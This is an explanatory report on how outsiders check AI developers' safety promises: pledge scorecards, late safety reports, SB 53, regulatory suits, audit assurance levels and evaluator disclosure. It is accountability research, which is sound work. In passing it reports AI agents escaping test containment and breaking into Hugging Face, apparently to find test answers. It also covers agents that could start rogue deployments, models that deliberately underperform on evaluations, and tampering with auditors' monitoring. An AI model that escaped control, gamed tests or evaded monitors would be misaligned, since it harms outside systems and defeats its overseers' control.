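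The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest. They blamed much of the disagreement on the pledge's vague wording.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

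| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Adversarial testing | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is partly due to the scoring method. Half of the companies didn't make audio or image models, so they had nothing to mark, but they got full points anyway. "Not applicable" would have been a more accurate finding for them. The other eight companies averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

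The paper gives two average scores for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. Palantir, a data analysis company, seems to be the reason. The text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero, but the results table gives it 100%, which accounts for the whole difference. The lower figure is probably right, because the text also states that no company got full marks. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

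A zero means only that the search did not find sufficient evidence from the company. Public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments in which companies promised to publish anything, so a company could score zero on weight security and still have excellent security. Companies also have a fair reason to keep some security details from thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators for weight security, so companies can evidently disclose something.

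A zero for public reporting is harder to excuse. All 16 companies described what their models could do, and doing so also helps to sell the models, but only five met the indicator for reporting safety evaluations. Even OpenAI missed the points for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses. Still, some of these zeros may not be broken promises, because the pledge covered only models above a certain level of capability, while Wang and colleagues scored each company on its main model.

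The researchers gave a point for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against its pledge, so a point doesn't prove that the company fully kept the pledge. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some sexual exploitation of children.

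The researchers did not give companies credit for every claim they made. Meta argued that it had shared information about risks by publishing documents on its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce got no point for citing its bounty programme because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

An email to Salesforce might have answered that question, but the paper doesn't describe a stage where companies could reply. In Stanford's transparency index, such replies raised scores by almost 10 points on average, so some of the zeros in this paper might also have changed.

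The six members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked in the top six and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. One of the 30 indicators favors members slightly, because companies earned it largely by belonging to the Forum. Members are also the companies with the most staff to write reports, so the gap doesn't show that membership made them keep their promises.

### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

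The Seoul pledge is easier to check because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by a set deadline, the Paris summit, which opened on February 10, 2025.

Ten of the 16 original signatories had published one by then: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's inclusion is doubtful because its document was a draft that applied only to unspecified future models. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months but took about six, until August.

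The number has apparently changed little since. METR's December 2025 comparison covered frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. These were the same ten companies plus Magic and Nvidia, which had joined the pledge later. The original signatories missing from the comparison are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi.

METR was comparing frameworks, not auditing the pledge, so a company's absence from its list doesn't prove that the company published nothing. A checker would still have to search each company's website and ask the company for the document. IBM and Mistral have also signed the EU Code, so they may have written a framework for the AI Office, but they wouldn't fulfill a promise to publish by keeping it private.

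### Late and missing reports in 2025

Three releases in 2025 led to accusations that companies had broken their promises on transparency:

| Model | Release | First safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Mid-April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No system card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 |

Google told the news site TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It published a short model card about three weeks after the release, before general availability, and a longer report later that month. Google's explanation is weak because the White House pledge covers significant public releases, and Google had opened the "experimental" model to free users within days. But the pledge sets no deadline for the report. A fair finding would be that Google technically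 kept the pledge but published too late to serve much of its purpose, since people had been using the model for weeks without the safety results.

In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge as well. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. This accusation is harder to prove because the Seoul pledge commits companies to being open about how they manage risk but doesn't require a report for each model.

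OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. Whether that reason is valid depends on which version of the White House pledge applies. Wang and colleagues point out that the scope changed between the first two rounds of signing. The July 2023 text, which OpenAI signed, covered models more powerful than the industry frontier, with GPT-4 as one example. The September text covered models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model. GPT-4.1 was clearly better than the GPT-4 of 2023, but OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models by April 2025. OpenAI owed the public a report if "frontier" in the July text means the frontier of 2023, but probably didn't if the frontier moves forward over time. It published some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a new web page in May.

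xAI took six weeks to publish a model card for Grok 4, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly for the delay. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but that didn't explain why it had withheld the results. The delay was the longest of the three, yet it is the hardest to call a broken promise, because xAI never signed the White House pledge. Companies that promise less are harder to catch breaking their word, and any ranking based only on kept promises would reward them for it.

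OpenAI, at least, seems to have become more punctual in 2026, publishing system cards with GPT-5.3-Codex in February and GPT-6.2 in November. California law now requires developers to publish a report no later than the day they release a new frontier model. That deadline wouldn't cover every release, since a model like GPT-4.1 might fall below the law's computing threshold.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

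A promise about safeguards is harder to check than a promised date. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking such a promise. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards at that rating, to stop models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

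OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required, not that they were in place. In the safety report released with the model, it had said the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify it.

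There are therefore two questions to settle. The first is what the framework means:

- If a "High" cyber rating is enough to trigger the safeguards, OpenAI broke its promise by releasing the model without them.
- If the model must also have long-range autonomy, OpenAI kept its promise only if the model lacked it.

The second question is whether the model fell below the framework's threshold for autonomy, as OpenAI concluded. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and on the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes OpenAI's conclusion less convincing, but those benchmarks may not measure the same thing as the framework's threshold.

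Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and thought the wording wasn't ambiguous. Even if it was, OpenAI had written it and could have revised it before the release. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, because otherwise people could gain by drafting badly. The same principle seems fair for a safety framework, though a court might not apply it to one.

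The public record alone is probably not enough to tell whether OpenAI broke the promise. It is much clearer that OpenAI should have settled what the promise meant before applying it, because it wanted to release the model in question.

California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, hasn't announced any finding on the complaint. His office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

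### How SB 53 makes a promise enforceable

The Midas Project could cite SB 53, which had taken effect five weeks earlier. The law penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks and for misleading the public about whether they have followed them.

Ambiguity in a company's framework helps it more against a claim that it made a misleading statement than against a claim that it failed to carry out its safeguards. The ban on misleading statements exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith, so if OpenAI sincerely misread its own framework, it might have a defence for saying it had complied. That exemption doesn't cover a failure to carry out the safeguards. To win on that point, OpenAI would need to persuade a court that its reading was correct.

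Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, notes in a brief on SB 53 that without routine checks, enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The group also points out that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. A checker should therefore compare the company's conduct with the version of the framework in force on the day of the release.

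*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked for a stricter version after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Consumer protection law is older and much broader than SB 53. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. A practice is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The White House pledge was voluntary, but it can be illegal for a company to falsely tell customers that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities.

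*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on September 30 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, amid scrutiny of security incidents they hadn't previously disclosed. Two weeks later, the FTC sent each company a formal demand for documents, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the details, which came from an unnamed person familiar with the investigation. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also planned to make executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations.

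A deception case would need both marketing materials and evidence about security incidents. Investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its own records show, but outsiders working from public documents can't.

The FTC can demand documents without accusing a company of anything, and it may find nothing illegal. It could also have trouble using a safety framework in a deception case, because few consumers have read one and the agency might have to show that the promise affected their decisions. A claim in an advertisement or on a product page would be easier to use.

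### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds in its heading: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a whole community shares. The heading does not list SB 53 as a ground.

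The claim under the Unfair Competition Law is the most relevant to promises. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in secure environments that models couldn't escape. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

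The nuisance claim is based on the danger that OpenAI's testing allegedly poses to anyone with a computer connected to the internet, so the state could win that claim without showing that OpenAI broke a promise or made an inaccurate public statement.

SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk, so it would not have applied easily to the attack itself. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

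The possible penalties are hard to estimate because they depend on how a court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, and a million people would make the total $5 billion. The state also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to stop the practices. The orders could matter more to OpenAI than the money if they changed how it tests its models.

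These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, and said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. It responded to the suit by saying it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Later improvements don't show whether the earlier assurances were true.

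A check of public records can also miss a lot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state's investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both counts define an incident the same way, an outsider relying on OpenAI's publications would have found about a third of the total. The state subpoenaed OpenAI and still complains that it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

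Others have brought similar claims. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they falsely told users ChatGPT was safe. Four nonprofits sued five AI developers in California that same November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the same state law as Bonta's suit. Unlike SB 53, that law lets private plaintiffs sue if they have lost money or property, so a watchdog that finds a broken promise may be able to sue, but only if it can show that the company's conduct caused it such a loss.

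## What an outside audit of a company's claims involves

Public records can't settle most claims about what happens inside a company. If a developer announces that it monitors its staff's use of a new model, the public can't read the logs, but an auditor can ask for them. The value of the audit then depends on whether the company hands them over and whether the auditor is free to report what they contain.

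### Testing, verifying and auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, distinguishes between activities that people often lump together. Take the claim "internal use of this model is monitored":

- **Testing** measures something. An outside team could plant acts of sabotage and count how many the monitor catches.
- **Verification** confirms whether a particular claim is true. The team could compare the monitor's logs with records of who used the model and when.
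- **An audit** can include both, and also compares the company's practices with a standard, using non-public information. The auditor might ask whether staff act on alarms, whether the company has other internal models that nobody monitors, and whether all this matches its safety framework.

A company's claim can be false even if the test result is good. For example, a monitor could catch 99% of planted sabotage while half of the company's teams had it switched off.

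According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that former OpenAI employees founded to set standards for AI audits. Several of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that test models, so they might get more work if audits became common. Their main argument is still reasonable. Companies have to keep many safety details confidential, so somebody independent has to look at those details on the public's behalf.

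### An audit from start to finish

The auditor first needs a standard, which could be a law, an industry code or the company's own safety framework. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough yet. If the auditor uses only the company's framework, a company with weak promises can pass easily. Accountants have a general procedure, ISAE 3000, for checking things other than past financial results. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a blog post by the auditing firm BABL AI, recommends it for AI. The procedure separates the roles in an audit, such as who is responsible for what is being examined and who measures it, but auditors still need criteria for what counts as safe.

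Next, the two sides agree on which models, risks and teams the auditor will examine. A narrow audit can be accurate and still mislead. A company might offer its best-behaved chatbot for inspection and leave out a research model with fewer safeguards, or submit a well-protected public product and leave out its carelessly stored model weights. A company that picks the questions will probably pick ones it can answer, so the auditor should be free to choose the methods and to widen the scope if something looks wrong. It also helps to write down in advance which results would count as a failure.

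The contract also specifies who pays the auditor. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a more agreeable one next year, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that rely on a few large clients. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. No single client could then cut off an evaluator's income. But the Forum's members are among the companies that need auditing, so someone else should decide which evaluators get the money.

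Auditors can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send it prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and white-box access includes the weights. To audit the company as well as the model, auditors also need internal documents, incident records and interviews with staff. Without the auditors noticing, the company might supply a version of the model that differs from the one people use, or record the auditors' test questions and train its next model on them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

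Auditors then collect evidence by rerunning some of the company's tests, reading records, questioning staff and trying to defeat safeguards. They usually have to rely on samples. If the monitor was off during 2% of internal sessions, an auditor who checked 100 sessions at random would have a 13% chance of missing the problem. Checking 300 would cut that chance to about 0.2%. Neither figure applies if the company chose the sessions. The model may also mislead the auditor by deliberately doing poorly on a dangerous-capability evaluation.

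The company should see a draft of the audit report so that it can correct mistakes, such as a misread log. But correcting facts can turn into bargaining over conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend allowing comments only at set points, keeping a record of the company's objections and the auditor's answers, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration. Companies may also fix problems before the report comes out, which is good for safety, but the report should still include the auditor's original findings.

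If a company can veto publication, the public will see only the favourable audits, so the contract should settle in advance what the public will see. Brundage and colleagues propose that the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report, and that the company can publish a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

Finally, an audit needs follow-up. The audit report should list the conditions its conclusions depend on, such as the filters in use, and the conclusions should lapse when those conditions change. Governance might need a thorough review once or twice a year, while a major release or serious incident should trigger a separate review. There is no agreement yet on how big a change has to be before the auditor must return. Without a rule, a company could keep advertising a good result for a system it no longer runs.

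### Four assurance levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve:

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of one system, its written reasoning, a few internal documents, key staff | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
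| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from across the company | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously | White-box access to every model, and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
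| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of cheating; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |

They call the cost estimates very uncertain.

For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. In January they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if serious investment began soon.

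An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues admit that some other industries wouldn't call such a check an audit. An AAL-2 auditor relies on direct evidence and can catch carelessness or cherry-picked results, but still assumes that the company isn't actively lying. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for situations in which that assumption would be too risky, such as an arms-control-style agreement between the United States and China.

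### One claim at each level

"Internal use of this model is monitored" is too vague to audit. It could mean that software checks everything the model does, or that an employee glances at a chart once a week. Suppose the company makes the claim definite: an automatic monitor checks every action the model takes on the company's systems, and a person reviews each serious alarm within a day. An auditor might then reach these conclusions:

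| Level | Main evidence | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's documents and interviews with key staff | "The company told us that it monitors the model this way. In three weeks we found nothing to contradict it." |
| AAL-2 | Randomly chosen logs, alarm records and interviews in several departments | "The monitor was running in all 300 sessions we checked. Staff reviewed 48 of 50 serious alarms within a day." |
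| AAL-3 | Two years of monitoring data, compared with records of all the company's computing power | "We found no substantial use of the model without the monitor." |
| AAL-4 | The same comparison, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and several independent teams | "We found no substantial use without the monitor, and we would very probably have detected an attempt to hide it." |

In this example, the AAL-2 auditor finds that the claim is slightly false because staff reviewed two alarms late. An AAL-1 auditor would probably have missed that, since the managers who described the policy might not have known about the delays.

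Even the AAL-4 conclusion shows only that the monitor was running. The company would need to make a separate claim about how much sabotage the monitor catches, and the auditor would need to test that claim.

### What auditors should disclose about their own work

Readers also need to know who carried out a check and under what conditions. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard format for this, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts. An audit card covers:

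1. **Who:** the auditors' expertise and track record, anonymised if necessary.
2. **What:** the system and the purpose of the check, and which changes would make the findings obsolete.
3. **How:** the methods, and how to interpret the scores.
4. **Access and resources:** what the auditors could see, and how much time, money and computing power they had.
5. **Integrity:** how the company or anyone else selected the auditors, and who paid them.
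6. **Review:** whether anyone independent checked the work, and how to request a correction.

Auditors also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They can put all this in a section of an existing report, such as a system card.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each up to 2 points per item. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Many of the 20 were developers' reports on their own models, to which questions about choosing an auditor don't apply well. But all seven reports from outside bodies, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, scored zero for integrity. The scores measure only disclosure, so these evaluators may have had good arrangements they didn't describe.

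Independent evaluators have since written their own standard. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the launch of a network of evaluation organisations, promised a new standard for independent evaluations. Brundage and colleagues describe the Forum's standard, AEF-1, as the first for frontier AI evaluation. It covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and constraints on publication. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Their pay can't depend on the results, and they must be free to choose their methods.

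Governments have also published advice. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. It is meant for third-party evaluators but does not cover adversarial testing or how to interpret results.

Developers' own guidance concentrates on the test itself. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the playbook calls for assessments to disclose the system, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Readers also need to know who paid for the assessment and who could block its publication. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says its members use outside assessments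 "where appropriate", which largely leaves each company to decide when that is.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A certificate shows that an outside body has checked the organisation's management processes, such as how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. A business customer may find this a useful sign that a supplier is well organised.

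The certificate doesn't show that a particular model is safe. MLCommons (2026) points out that the standard sets procedural and governance requirements, but not the measurements needed to show that a model stays within acceptable risk limits. MLCommons was announcing its own assurance programme at the time, so it had a reason to stress this gap, but the distinction is sound. For example, a certified company might have an excellent procedure for choosing a monitor and still choose one that misses a third of sabotage.

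### Which laws require an audit

California has twice come close to requiring outside audits. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire third-party auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed the audit requirement that the Legislature added to SB 53 and then removed. Starting in 2030, auditors would have checked every year whether large developers were following their own safety protocols. The delay would have given the young auditing industry time to grow.

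New York doesn't require audits either, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois is therefore the only one of the three states that requires them. Developers have also made voluntary promises about outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026.

The Illinois duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's text settles some of the choices in an audit and leaves others open:

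| Step | What the Act provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The Act's rules on safety frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements | Whether the company's framework is strict enough |
| Scope | Compliance with those rules, and the company's internal controls | Whether the company met its deadlines for reporting incidents, which are in another part of the Act |
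| Auditor | Experience with experts in frontier-model safety; no financial interest on either side; a fee that doesn't depend on the results | The company still chooses and pays the auditor |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | The company may restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to work on site |
| Evidence | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Which standards, and what assurance level |
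| Company's comments | Nothing | How far the company can influence a draft |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days, with a redacted copy for the state | The company makes the redactions |
| Follow-up | Recommendations where the auditor finds material deviations, and a new audit every year | Whether the company must follow the recommendations |

The Illinois Act limits the audit to compliance with one of its sections, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general. The auditor would still see how the company plans to handle incidents, because the company's framework has to cover that.

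The report must also name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, explain the methods and include the lead auditor's signature. This is much of what an audit card requires. Because the Act sets no assurance level, one company could probably comply with a few weeks of document review while another paid for months of testing. Readers will have to check the methods section to see how thorough an audit was.

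OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before 2028, which would let them find problems before they have to publish them.

### Objections to audits

Cost is a weak objection to audits for the largest companies. A $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that Illinois requires to have one, though staff time and delayed releases may cost more than the audit fee. A company that accepts these costs voluntarily could also fall behind a rival that doesn't, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want the whole industry to take part.

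Leaks are a more serious worry, because an auditor with white-box access could expose a company's most valuable secrets, and one that works for several rivals could carry ideas between them. Companies in other industries limit this risk by making outsiders work on site or on monitored computers, and by dividing sensitive material among different people. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Such precautions can weaken an audit. For example, an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to spot a contradiction between two long documents.

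There are also too few auditors, and many people with the right expertise own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They also suggest training academics and combining specialist groups with large accounting firms.

It is also harder for auditors to stay independent in a small industry. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and there may not be that many available. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

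Critics can also fairly ask what standards auditors would apply. Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, to set standards and inspect the auditors. Until such a body exists, auditors can check whether companies keep their own promises, as long as the auditors also comment on how demanding those promises are.

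Finally, an audit may reassure people more than it should. Financial auditors have struggled with this for years because the public tends to think an audit guarantees there was no fraud. Stating the assurance level and what the auditor could have missed should help. A company could still advertise that it had "passed an independent audit" and mention "limited assurance" only in the report. That might be risky in Illinois, where the Act bans large developers from making materially misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks.

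## What outside checks have been done and what they found

Outsiders have tested, reviewed and investigated AI companies' work many times, mostly because the companies invited them. Few of these checks come close to the audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, since the checkers rarely had an agreed standard or the right to look wherever they wanted. The terms vary a lot, and they affect how much each result proves:

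| Check | Who chose the scope | Access | Who paid | Who controlled publication | Effect on the company's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Not specified by OpenAI | The model, in long simulated attacks | British government | Not specified by OpenAI | Supported OpenAI's warning about long attacks |
| METR's assessment of GPT-5, 2025 | Apparently METR | The model and some confidential information | No fee | OpenAI had to approve the report | Reassuring on three kinds of catastrophic risk |
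| OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, 2025 | Each tester | Public models, with some safeguards relaxed | Each used its own staff | Each tester published its own results | Exposed weaknesses, but tested no single claim |
| METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, 2025 | Anthropic's report set the subject | Anthropic's argument and some non-public material | No fee | METR published its own review | Agreed with the conclusion, disputed parts of the argument |
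| METR's review of four companies' internal models, 2026 | METR designed the exercise | The best internal models, with their raw reasoning | No fee | METR, but companies could redact their own information or withdraw | Gave a general verdict, not one for each company |
| METR and Redwood Research's Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | OpenAI set the dates and limited the subject | About 1,300 transcripts, 70,000 messages and files, and nine researchers | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use | METR, but OpenAI could redact non-public information | Corrected OpenAI's account of the motive; left its claims about detection and customer data untested |

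### Testing before release

Companies' system cards name the outside testers, but the testers' own reports usually give more detail about the terms they worked under. METR explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It does accept free access and tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so a company can still withhold the access METR needs for its next assessment.

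METR sometimes tests models without the developer's involvement. It tested V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, this way, whereas it assessed GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 in partnership with their developers. DeepSeek had published the weights of both its models, so METR didn't need permission to run them. A tester working alone has complete control over what it publishes, but it can't ask the company how it trained the model or how it uses the model internally.

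Testers may give up some control over their reports in return for information from the developer. In its assessment of GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR said no other report on its website had needed such approval. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, surviving on its own outside human control, or committing sabotage.

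This conclusion may well be right, but the approval clause makes it weaker evidence, because readers can't know whether OpenAI would have approved the opposite conclusion. METR at least disclosed the clause, so readers can allow for it. Most outside evaluators in the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored disclosed less.

Government institutes don't depend on companies for money, though they usually need a company's cooperation to test a model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute has tested GPT-5.6 Sol on long simulated hacking operations. In its July statement on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) cited those results as evidence that such models could increasingly sustain complex attacks over long periods, which the attack itself had just demonstrated outside a simulation.

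The institute's results were a fair warning about what the model could do. The institute didn't check whether OpenAI could contain a model with those abilities, and containment turned out to be the weaker point. A system card can list several outside tests of a model even if none of them covered the company's own security.

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites, and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

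### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models, such as filters, so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was much less willing to help. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers.

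Rivals make good testers in some ways because they have the expertise, already have suitable tests, and don't depend on each other for fees. But each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have encouraged both to be polite. Anthropic had developed its tests while working on Claude, so those tests may have been better at finding some kinds of failure than others.

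OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, so Anthropic's results from the exercise gave the public some outside evidence on how that model handled dangerous requests. But the results came late for customers choosing a new model, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August and the exercise didn't cover it.

### METR's reviews of risks inside companies

METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report and agreed that the risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe was very low, but disagreed with some of the reasoning and evidence. This kind of review can catch a weak step in the argument or an overconfident estimate, but is less likely to catch a problem that Anthropic didn't know about, because the reviewers start from the case the company chose to make.

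METR next examined several companies at once and wrote its own assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR confidential information on how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company before writing the public one.

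METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it highly resistant to being found and shut down. METR expected their ability to make such deployments resistant to grow substantially within months.

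METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI so far. METR is praising its own work, but the access was unusual, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. That is a clear improvement on the terms for GPT-5.

METR was also frank about what it had conceded:

- Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, until it had approved the use of its confidential information.
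- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted this publicly only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment.
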